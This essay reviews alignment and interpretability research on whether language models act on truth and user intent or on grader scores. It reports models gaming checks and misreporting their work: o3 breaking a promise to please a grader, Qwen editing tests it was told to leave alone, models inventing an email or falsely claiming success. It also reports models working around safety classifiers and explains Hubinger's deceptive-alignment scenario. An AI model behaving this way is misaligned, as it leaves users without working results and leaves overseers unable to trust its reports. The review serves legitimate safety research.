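Even as evidence of encoding, these descriptions need care, because a tool that writes sentences is far more flexible than a linear probe and may add its own inferences. The tool's description might say that someone is dodging a filter when the activation encodes only "an unusual way of writing a web address". To check for this, researchers could run the same action in a conversation where the user has allowed internet access. If the description still mentions a forbidden workaround, it can't be tracking the user's prohibition.

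Another limitation is that the readings come from transcripts the researchers had already singled out as concerning, so they don't show how often the model breaks a limit while representing it. The Mythos Preview analysis is stronger evidence that the model represents such limits, because it used several methods and described the pattern as frequent.

That analysis also included steering experiments, which test whether the model uses a representation. Steering with features related to transgression made the behaviour more likely in some contexts. In others it made the behaviour less likely, because the violation became more salient and the model grew cautious or refused. So the model sometimes uses its representation of a limit, and in some contexts this makes it less likely to cross that limit. Anthropic also found that certain emotion-related directions affect how likely destructive actions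 are.

### Grasping the intent only when asked

The evidence counts against the rival explanation that the model doesn't consider the user's intent until someone asks about it. If that were true, its reasoning and activations would show no sign of the intent while it acts, but in some transcripts models acknowledge the rules and break them anyway. The Mythos readings are weaker evidence against the same prediction. A reminder beforehand should also improve the model's behaviour, but o3 still planned hacks in at least 14 of 20 runs with METR's instructions.

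But "do not cheat" is a general reminder that doesn't make the model compare a particular plan with what the user wants, whereas METR's question did. A more direct test would have the model write its plan, answer METR's question about it and then continue. If the model had only overlooked the user's intent, it should abandon the plan after answering that the plan goes against that intent.

Some violations are probably accidental. In one METR task, models were allowed only a small set of operations but often used others. METR left this task out of its count because the models may have forgotten the rule.

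### Following the scorer instead of the user

Another explanation is that the model mistakes the scorer's wishes for the user's, so it thinks the user wants whatever raises the score. This may have happened on the tasks where o3 called its hacks compliant, but it doesn't fit the plan that o3 rejected ten times. There, o3 distinguished the user's intention from the high score, so if the scorer's wishes motivated it, they competed with the user's.

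These two possibilities make different predictions about a model that learns that the scorer and the people it works for want different things. A confused model should stop following the scorer, while a model motivated by the score should carry on. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They took these steps:

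1. Write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

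If G is the grader, D the other party and f the behaviour, the result is the gap

R(G wants f, D does not) − R(D wants f, G does not)

where R is the rate of f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The second party is essential, because a model that learns only that graders like f may infer that users like it as well, and do it for their sake.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as a percentage.

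| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version had learned what the leadership wanted but mostly did what the grader wanted. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second task, which involved falsifying records. On coding style, where neither choice is wrong, the model's preference for the grader over users grew during training, while its preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

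Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. This problem affects a comparison between early and late versions of the same model less than it affects a single measurement.

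This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that represents its developers' wishes but puts the score first. It is weaker evidence about models on the market, which have had safety training. Anthropic studied how much another version of Mythos 5 represented its grader during coding training. Readings of its activations often mentioned a grader when the text did not, though mostly they noted only that one existed. Steering against this representation lowered the model's reward and made the model less likely to say that it had followed the user's instructions or to advertise its good conduct. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions, not their content. In transcripts of real use inside the company, the readings seldom mentioned a grader. Following the grader therefore doesn't seem to account for much of what that model does for users.

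### Finishing the task without its limits

A request usually comes with a goal and some limits, many unspoken. A model might be motivated much more by the goal than by the limits. Such a model would probably violate limits that stand in the way of the goal, but still give the user the result they asked for.

Some of the evidence from Claude models fits this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Anthropic judges that the model's aim was to complete the user's task and not "any independent goal". In a test of Mythos 5, researchers made computer tasks impossible to complete as intended, for example by asking the model to forward an email that didn't exist. The right response is to report the problem, but models sometimes invent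 the email and send it. Mythos 5 did such things somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, but instructions against them still helped, which suggests that such limits have some influence on the model's behaviour.

An invented email, however, only looks like what the user asked for. Many reward hacks have the same flaw. For example, a program that returns the scorer's stored answer is useless outside the test. Rogero also cites an analysis by the company Transluce of real coding sessions, which found that models often falsely claimed success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2 per cent of sessions, this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. A model motivated by the result itself would have no reason to claim a success it hadn't achieved.

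The promise experiment also counts against this explanation, at least for the late version of o3. A model motivated by completing the task should break its promise whichever behaviour the grader rewards. The late version broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had learned that the leadership wanted the task completed. It seems to have been motivated to complete the task mainly because it expected the grader to reward completion.

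Roth and colleagues found that models hack more in harder games. A model could do this because it is motivated by finishing the task or by the score, since difficulty blocks the honest route to both. To separate these motives, researchers could use a task where the honest solution works but scores badly, and the hack scores well but produces nothing the user can use. A model motivated by finishing the task should choose the honest solution, even if it ignores other limits along the way, and a model motivated by the score should choose the hack.

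## Internal states that drive a network's choices

The promise experiment with o3 could not show which internal state made the model give more weight to the grader's wishes than to the leadership's. Several research groups have looked inside networks for states that determine choices rather than only represent facts about the situation.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. Each model wrongly accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. The researchers used these mistakes to check whether the model's activations grouped requests by how harmful they were or by how the model responded.

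For an activation h, they computed

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The result depended on the position in the text. At the last token of the request, s was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model went on to accept, and mostly negative for harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the user's text, the signs reversed, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The models therefore seem to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

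When a model accepts a request that has a positive score at the first position, it may be encoding a concept without acting on it, or the request's wording may just resemble that of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the signals by steering. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

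To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Direction added to a harmless request | Response to the request | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | helps | No |
| Harmfulness | refuses more often | shifts towards Certainly |
| Refusal | refuses | mostly stays No |

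The harmfulness direction made the model refuse in one case and answer affirmatively in the other, so it can't simply have made words of refusal more likely. It changed the model's judgement of the request. The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" even where "No" meant that the request was harmless.

Training can also change a model's response without changing its judgement of harm. After further training on examples of accepting harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed.

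Neither signal is obviously a motive. The harmfulness signal describes the request, much as the number t in the toy networks described a statement. The refusal signal is closer to the output, but it looks like a decision already made, or a habit of using certain words. A motive would have to explain why the network gives harm more weight than helpfulness in one case and less in another, which requires a state that represents how good or bad each option is.

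### A direction that predicts preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such an evaluative representation. In their example, one can represent an ice cream as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). They first measured the preferences of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

They offered each model two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests, and had it choose one to carry out. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task. The estimate assumes that a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ, so that

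P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If two tasks have averages of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the first task 76 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict μ from the activation at the end of the task's description. They call the probe's weights the preference vector, and they put it through three tests.

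The vector should predict choices. On tasks outside its training data, the probe's scores correlated with the models' utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. A probe could score well by detecting a task's subject rather than the model's attitude to it, so the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that only represents a text's content. This baseline did worse for both models.

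The vector's score for a task should also change when the model's evaluation of the task changes. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each, and put each task in a conversation with a response that carried it out. Gemma's probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored them 1.15 higher. The baseline scored them lower in both cases, by 3.23 and then by 1.01, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. With milder prompts, such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks involving cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

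Finally, changing the state should change the choice. The researchers added the vector to the tokens that describe one task and subtracted it from those that describe the other. As they raised the strength from its most negative to its most positive setting, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent. A random direction had no effect. They could not produce a similar swing in Qwen.

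Even Gemma's choices may not depend on this direction. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of research on states that resemble pleasure and displeasure, Williams (2026) points out that deleting the direction left natural choices essentially unchanged. Toy network A likewise responded to a strong push on t without depending on it. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions, at right angles to the preference vector, that track preferences. If the network uses several of them, the rest may make up for a deleted one. The steering result shows that this state can drive the network's choices, but how much it normally does so is still unknown.

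### Expected success and preferred words

A state can also evaluate how things are going instead of comparing options. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward expected from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The value axis is the average activation after the words that satisfy the rule minus the average before them, measured in the first paragraph written after the player discovered the rule.

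On competition maths problems, activations along the axis dropped just before the model backtracked. Steering upwards made the model less likely to backtrack and more likely to judge its answer correct, while steering downwards had the opposite effects. The axis therefore influences whether the model continues a line of reasoning or turns back from it.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether preference training could raise the value of something arbitrary. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a network on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Afterwards, they placed each word from a list in the model's reply and measured its position on the axis. The preferred word had the highest value in 21 per cent of trials before training, about chance level, and in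 36.2 per cent afterwards. The training did not refer to the axis, so the rise is a side effect of rewarding the choice.

The rise also doesn't show that the model chooses the word because of its value. The researchers saw no similar increase when the word appeared in the user's list, before the choice, and steering to raise an option's value there didn't make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects how confident the model is in its own course rather than how desirable the word is. Two of their other results fit this reading. When the trained models had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote fewer explanatory comments in their code. Training on the answers to one benchmark raised the value of answers on that benchmark but not on another.

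### Identical text and different choices

A model steered with a pleasant mood writes pleasant things, and a model that later reads them may choose based on the words alone. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ruled out this explanation by keeping every visible word the same. Their direction for valence, the goodness or badness of a state, is the average activation for short passages about states such as contentment and relief, minus the average for passages about states such as distress and dread, after removing patterns that also vary in neutral text.

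The design relies on the KV cache, the store of keys and values that a model computes for each token it has read and that its attention steps look up later. Two caches can differ even if the text behind them is the same. The experiment has four steps:

1. With steering off, the model writes twelve short passages about being in two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six passages for each.
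2. The researchers run the finished text through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the turns about one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in.
4. They compare the answer with the one it gives when it has read the same text without any steering.

The choice margin is

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and the effect of the hidden state is m with the steered cache minus m with the unsteered one. An effect of 1 would turn an even choice into one of about 73 to 27.

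In five of the seven models tested, positive steering clearly moved the choice towards the zone and negative steering moved it away. Larger doses generally had larger effects, and steering along random directions had much less effect. The effect changed sign when these models were asked which zone they would rather avoid, so the steering had not simply made one zone's name more likely. Most models could also still repeat what they had written about a zone, which suggests that the steering had not disrupted their memory of the text.

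To find out when in training this dependence arises, Berg and Kaiser used OLMo-2-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, still small after training on example answers, and close to its final size after DPO. Yet the valence directions computed at the different stages were almost identical. Preference training therefore seems to have connected choice to a concept that the base model already encoded.

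That would directly show how a model comes to use a concept it encodes. But the evidence comes from one family of models, and a base model has had little training in answering questions about what it would choose, so some of the growth may come from the model learning to make choices of any kind.

The hidden state also seems to be tied to the zone rather than to whoever visited it. Steering passages about visits by a woman called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits did. It also moved the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone, by at least as much. A stored belief that one zone is a good place would produce the same results, because the model could use that belief to choose for anyone.

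### When a task is going badly

The studies described so far concern choices that don't affect a user. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied reward hacking, in which a model may break a user's explicit instructions. They had three models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, in which the task went either well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gives a direction they call task badness.

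They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest program could pass, and told it not to change the tests. In runs where the model edited the tests anyway, task badness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the typical activation size over the ten turns before the first edit. It hardly rose in the other runs. However, 73 per cent of the honest runs reached the level at which others cheated, so reaching that level was not enough to trigger cheating.

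The table shows how often the model cheated on two of these tasks when the researchers steered along the direction. The dose is a fraction of the typical activation size.

| Dose | First task (per cent) | Second task (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | |
| −0.375 | 10 | |
| −0.25 | 39 | |
| −0.125 | 83 | |
| 0 | 97 | 41 |
| +0.125 | | 75 |
| +0.25 | | 87 |

At a steering dose of −0.25, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. At +0.25, it recognised the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. These doses therefore changed how the model responded to the problem but largely preserved its understanding of it. At −0.5, steering also impaired that understanding, and in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. It never cheated at that dose, but this isn't evidence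 of honesty, because it no longer noticed the failures that lead to cheating.

Subtracting a direction for desperation reduced cheating on the first task less, to 64 per cent, and subtracting a random direction left it at its usual level. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the task badness direction into a part made up of emotion directions and a remainder that mostly concerns the state of the task. Cheating fell to 33 per cent when they subtracted the emotional part and was 70 per cent when they subtracted the remainder at the same strength. Much of the effect therefore comes from the emotional part, which is something like a bad mood.

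The pattern is weaker in other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction lowered cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent on a different coding task, but adding it did not raise cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked in both directions on one set of tasks but had no effect on another, whose instructions did not make clear whether the supposed cheat was forbidden. The steering strengths that worked in Qwen were also about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so the researchers think natural changes in task badness account for only part of the cheating.

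### Thin and thick criteria

An internal state that goes up in good situations and down in bad ones doesn't necessarily work like pleasure or displeasure. Williams makes this criticism of three earlier studies, on emotion concepts in Claude, on models' reports of how happy a conversation made them, and on a model trained to find its way through a maze. The studies identified states that can be positive or negative, vary in degree, occur at particular moments and respond to events in a regular way. Williams calls these criteria thin because other kinds of state would also meet them, such as a belief that gold is valuable, a desire for gold, or an actor's running record of a character's mood.

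The review then gives thicker criteria for a functional valenced state, which is one that plays the role of pleasure or displeasure whether or not the system feels anything:

- It should motivate the system to prolong or repeat what is good and to end or avoid what is bad. This includes acting on the state itself, as a person does by taking a painkiller.
- It may serve as a common currency, a single scale on which the system compares very different options and which produces its choices.
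- It should belong to the system itself, and differ from a record of how someone else feels or how a character would feel.
- It should bias thinking as moods do in people and animals, for instance by making ambiguous situations look worse.

The preference vector does best on common currency, the comparison of options on a single scale. The choices of any reasonably consistent agent can be summarised on such a scale, even if nothing inside the agent resembles it. Gilg and colleagues' steering provides stronger evidence because it shows that an internal state with this structure can produce choices, and Williams considers it the strongest evidence so far of such a mechanism. The mechanism would still be only a weak sign of valence, since a chess player can compare moves on a scale without enjoying any of them.

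Berg and Kaiser's paper, which appeared a month after the review, tests one of the missing criteria, whether a model acts on the state itself. They gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. The model used it on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering, 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. This resembles taking a painkiller, but the model could read the gloomy text it had written and was still being steered when it decided, so it might have reset the adjustment because its output looked wrong. This experiment did not rule out the influence of visible words, as their experiment on the choice of a zone did by using identical text.

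A network doesn't need anything like pleasure to be motivated by truth. Williams treats the possibility that a state is only a desire as a reason to doubt that it is valence, but a desire to answer truthfully would be what a motive for truth requires. A more serious alternative explanation is that the state is a belief about value, because a network can hold the same content as a belief or as a goal. A model might represent that people value honesty, or that an honest assistant would give a certain answer, and this representation might not influence its choices.

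### Whether the evaluations rest on truth or intent

The preference vector comes closest to showing that a network values truth. Gilg and colleagues gave both models true and false statements about questions the models could answer correctly. Each statement was either something a user asked the model to say or an answer already in the conversation. The vector's average scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. The probe was trained on choices between tasks, not labels for truth, so this result shows more than a truth probe would.

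But the model might favour true statements because users like them, because training rewarded them, or because assistants usually make them. The test included no conflict cases, in which one of these reasons would favour a false statement. The comparison with the text baseline is also less useful here than it was for the evil persona. When a prompt told the model that it must lie, the baseline's scores for true and false statements also reversed, so a reversal in the preference vector's scores would not rule out that the vector was responding to a description of the situation.

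It is similarly hard to tell whether the value axis tracks user intent. In the conversations that define it, the player satisfies the hidden rule and receives the user's +1 at the same time, so the axis could reflect giving the user what they want, getting a good score, or just being on course to finish.

Task badness provides some evidence that a network's internal evaluation of a task can differ from what the user intends. After Qwen edited the tests against its instructions, task badness fell from a peak of 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent in the last three turns, close to its level on solvable tasks. In honest runs that kept failing, it was still 5.6 per cent at the end. If task badness depended on whether the user was getting what they wanted, it should have stayed high, because Qwen had broken the user's rule and delivered a program that didn't work. Instead, it fell as though passing the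 tests had solved the problem. In GPT-OSS, task badness was also lower at the end of hacking runs than at the end of honest failures on these tasks. It didn't fall this way in Gemma, but Gemma's runs ended soon after the hack.

These studies show that some internal states can change a network's choices between tasks, between places, and between honest work and cheating. None shows that a network's evaluation of an option depends on truth or user intent as such.

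### An experiment that changes the facts and keeps the answers

An experimenter could test for a motive to be truthful by keeping the possible answers the same and changing which one is true. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge is open, and the network must choose between "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed". Earlier in the conversation, a reliable traffic report lists the bridge as open in some trials and closed in others. The user either wants to drive across it or hopes for an excuse to stay at home.

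The experimenter would first train a preference probe on choices between ordinary tasks that have nothing to do with truth. Let v be the probe's score for the reply "open" minus its score for "closed". Let t be +1 if the bridge is open and −1 if it is closed, and let u be +1 if the user hopes it is open and −1 otherwise. Made-up results might look like this:

| Bridge | User hopes for | t | u | v |
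|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| open | closed | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| closed | open | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| closed | closed | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Because the four cases are balanced, the average of t·v gives the weight of truth in the evaluation, and the average of u·v gives the weight of the user's hopes. Here the weights are 1.0 and 0.5, so v = t + 0.5u. A network that only sought approval would have a weight of 0 for t. To separate truth from reward, the experimenter could add a third factor, the answer the network expects a grader to prefer.

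These weights would still show only what the evaluation responds to. To test whether the evaluation affects the choice, the experimenter could copy the activations that carry the report's verdict from a run in which the bridge is open into one in which it is closed. The patch leaves the text unchanged, so the wording can't explain a shift in v. If v and the chosen reply both switch to "open", the experimenter would repeat the patch while holding v at its old value. If the reply then stays at "closed", that would indicate that truth affects the choice through the evaluation. If the reply switches anyway, the network has another route from the report to its answer, perhaps a tendency to repeat text from its input.

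Testing whether user intent motivates a network would require keeping a plan the same while changing the user's purpose. For example, a coding assistant could choose whether to delete an old test file so that all the tests pass. It has read in an earlier message that the file tests either a feature the company has dropped or one that customers rely on. Deleting the file raises the score equally in both cases, so a network that evaluates plans by the score should rate the deletion the same. If it evaluates them by what the user wants, it should rate the deletion lower when customers rely on the feature. The experimenter would have to repeat both tests on other topics to rule out a motive limited to these cases.

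## Does learning a concept make it an easy alignment target?

Researchers have not found an internal state that both drives a network's choices and depends on truth or user intent as such. Some nevertheless expect that it will be fairly easy to train a network to be motivated by such a concept. They reason that if the network already represents honesty, training only has to connect its behaviour to that representation, which should be much easier than building the concept from nothing.

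The argument has three premises:

1. A network trained on human data learns the concept, because the concept is a natural way to summarise the world.
2. A concept that the network has learned is available to be aimed at.
3. Rewarding conduct that fits the concept attaches the network's behaviour to that concept and not to a proxy.

A proxy is something that coincided with the intended concept in most of training, as a user's approval often coincides with truth. If all three premises hold, a concept that networks learn easily is also an easy alignment target. The difference between encoding a concept and being motivated by it gives us reason to doubt the third premise, but not the first.

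### Trees and human values

The fullest statement of the argument is Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks whether AI might come to pursue human values if developers carry on as they are. It starts with the example of a simulation of every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains everything there is to know about trees, but someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules are trees before they could find one in it. The same is true of human values in a molecular simulation of people. A model can therefore predict well without holding a concept in a form that anyone can identify.

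Yet trained networks often do represent "tree" in such a form, as a single unit or a direction. Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is natural if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of one molecule in a trunk makes no detectable difference across a valley, because the random motion of the air in between masks its effect. But knowing that the thing is a tree still tells you something about distant trees. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to use such summaries, and networks with different designs should arrive at similar ones.

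Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple encoding of human values, even though these look like a poor candidate because evolution assembled them from many separate rules of thumb. He argues that trees are just as messy underneath, and thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. His quick test of whether a concept is natural is whether people can usually grasp it from a few examples without a definition. They can with human values, but often can't with evolutionary fitness. He later gave at least an 85 per cent chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less certain that the concept of "human values" is itself one.

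For the concept of truth, we have better evidence than a thought experiment, because linear probes recover something close to it from many networks. But two networks can share a concept and still disagree about borderline cases. One critic of Wentworth predicted that networks trained on different pictures would classify saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees differently. Such disagreements hardly matter for sorting photographs, but they could matter a lot for a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its concept, because the search may lead it to these odd cases.

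### What it costs to point at a concept

The second premise can be put in terms of information. Suppose, unrealistically, that a network has a million concepts and that each has an address. Picking one out takes

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

however complicated the concept is. Describing human values from scratch would take vastly more. If training favours simple solutions, then a learned concept is a much more accessible target than one that the network would have to build as part of its goal.

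However, 20 bits are also enough to pick out "what the graders will approve of". A network that predicts people well needs concepts of both what they value and what various groups say they value. Learning makes all of these concepts easier to pick out, but feedback consists of what people say and do, so it will probably fit one of the concepts of stated values better. When a reader raised this objection, Wentworth agreed and gave it as his reason for expecting alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

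### Knowing and not caring

The standard objection to the third premise is summed up in an old slogan from Rob Bensinger, "the genie knows but doesn't care". Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI will be hard to align. Some people thought that a superintelligent AI would understand what we meant by our wishes and would therefore grant them. Bensinger replied that this understanding comes too late, because programmers have to write the AI's first goal before it is intelligent enough to help them. Once it is intelligent enough, he argued, it has no reason to replace that goal with the one they should have written.

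Nobody writes a language model's goal in code, so this version of the objection doesn't apply directly to language models. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point using ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication and get regular sleep, but has talked such people out of taking their medication and encouraged their delusions. The supplement also compares AI to a sociopath, who can attend any number of ethics lectures without being moved by them.

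These examples show that one can understand a moral rule without following it, so understanding doesn't guarantee motivation. They don't show how often someone understands a rule without being motivated by it. Most people who understand that cruelty is wrong are at least somewhat put off by it. And ChatGPT might give the right advice when asked about psychosis in general but fail to use it in a long conversation with a deluded user, which would be partly a failure to apply what it has learned.

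### Three ways to serve an objective

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors examined what could happen if training produces a network that pursues an objective of its own. They assumed that, after enough training on varied tasks, the network's behaviour would match what the developers reward. They described three ways it could come to match:

- **Internalising.** Training adjusts the network's own objective until it is the intended one.
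- **Pointing.** The network has a model of the intended objective as part of its picture of the world, and its own objective comes to refer to that model.
- **Modelling only.** The network knows what the intended objective is and serves it as a means to something else. They call this deceptive alignment.

They illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it only during the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this does best by going to A in both training runs, and a developer who watched only those runs would think it was aligned.

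The strategy makes sense only if the agent has an objective that extends beyond the present run, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of being changed to end. A network whose objective covers only its current answer has no reason to pretend for the sake of a later one.

Hubinger and his co-authors note that an internalised objective has to be written out in full inside the network, while the other two approaches can use the network's model of the world and so may be simpler. But those two take computation to work out the objective each time, and a deceptive network also has to keep checking for a chance to defect. Order also matters, because a network can only point to a model of the objective that it already has. If it meets the three conditions for deception by the time it has that model, it may already be pursuing the objective as a means to its own goal. In that case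 it earns full reward, and training puts little pressure on it to change that goal.

Natural abstraction therefore makes a network less likely to end up pursuing a crude approximation of honesty, since a good version is available. But it also provides the accurate model of the developers' wishes that a deceptive network needs.

Pointing can happen in practice. The late version of o3 changed its behavior when it read documents that described the grader as wanting different things. An objective written out in full would not have changed so readily. Something in the model seems to have referred to its picture of the grader, so training had produced a pointer, but the grader was the wrong party for it to point to.

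### The exchange over GPT-4

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He thought they had described two hard problems: specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and getting an AI to care about the outcomes that score well on it. Barnett claimed progress only on the first. He wrote that he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected AI to be unable to understand them.

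His claim depends on a difference between understanding values and making that understanding available. An AI that merely understood them might lie or say nothing, but anyone can ask GPT-4 how good an outcome is and usually get a sensible answer. Developers could use those answers to grade another system.

Some of MIRI's own texts supported Barnett. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's instructions left out other things Mickey cares about. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

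Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that he had always meant preferences. In his account, the complexity of human values matters because it makes an already hard target even harder to instil. Soares pointed to the abstract of his earlier paper, where he had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Bensinger said Barnett's clarification had helped him see the difference between understanding and a function people can consult, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem.

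Soares also disputed that GPT-4 had solved even the first problem. He argued that a powerful optimiser needs a concept that stays good when the optimiser pushes it far beyond the cases people can judge, so sensible answers to ethical dilemmas are not enough. Barnett found this standard unreasonable and thought it went beyond what MIRI had asked for in its older essays.

One reply compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random stranger with the same question. Placing the call takes very little code, but getting an answer doesn't make the machine act on it. A reader objected that the comparison is unfair because a language model could be part of the system itself, with access to the same knowledge and the full context of every decision.

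Barnett has a fair case on specification, although Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger dispute his reading of the older texts. AI that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person arrived earlier than MIRI's writings suggested, and the MIRI side conceded that they had not expected AI to use language so well so soon. This supports the first premise and part of the second. Barnett left the third open because he considered getting an AI to care an unsolved problem.

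Some participants questioned whether anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. One replied that language models do care about our preferences to some extent, and that the real issue was whether they still would once they had other motives, faced new situations or optimised much harder. This makes the question one of degree, as the switching point did for the toy networks.

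### Concepts that come before motives

Bensinger's genie has its goal before it understands its makers. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as helpfulness and honesty in pretraining, before later training shapes most of its conduct. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) grants that a network can have these concepts without being motivated by them. But he argues that learning them early makes it more likely that the network's motives will be built from them.

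He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have made early humans care about spreading their genes because they had no concept of genetic fitness. It gave them hunger, pain and affection instead. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest that evolution also used such proxies because acting on them takes little computation. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. This second reason still applies to a network that has the right concept. If checking whether an answer sounds agreeable takes less computation than checking whether it is true, training may favour the check for agreeableness.

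Other optimists go further than Carlsmith and claim that human values are easy both to learn and to connect to decisions, so networks will be aligned before they are capable enough to be dangerous. A critic objected that their examples were of networks judging what is moral, which shows only that the networks encode it. A better example would be training that connects a concept to a network's choices. Berg and Kaiser's results on OLMo may be such a case, since preference training seemed to connect the model's choices to a concept of good and bad states that it already had. If so, the results show that such a connection can form, but not that it forms as readily for a concept of truth.

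Carlsmith also notes that fairly simple training has produced models that mostly behave well, including in situations somewhat unlike their training, and he thinks people who count bad incidents as evidence should count good ones too. That is fair, but the good cases are evidence about the third premise only if they are conflict cases.

### Adding up the rewards

Suppose developers grade N episodes. In a share e of them, the target and a proxy call for different conduct, and in a share q of those the graders favour the proxy. The number of episodes that favour the target minus the number that favour the proxy is

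N·e·(1 − q) − N·e·q = N·e·(1 − 2q)

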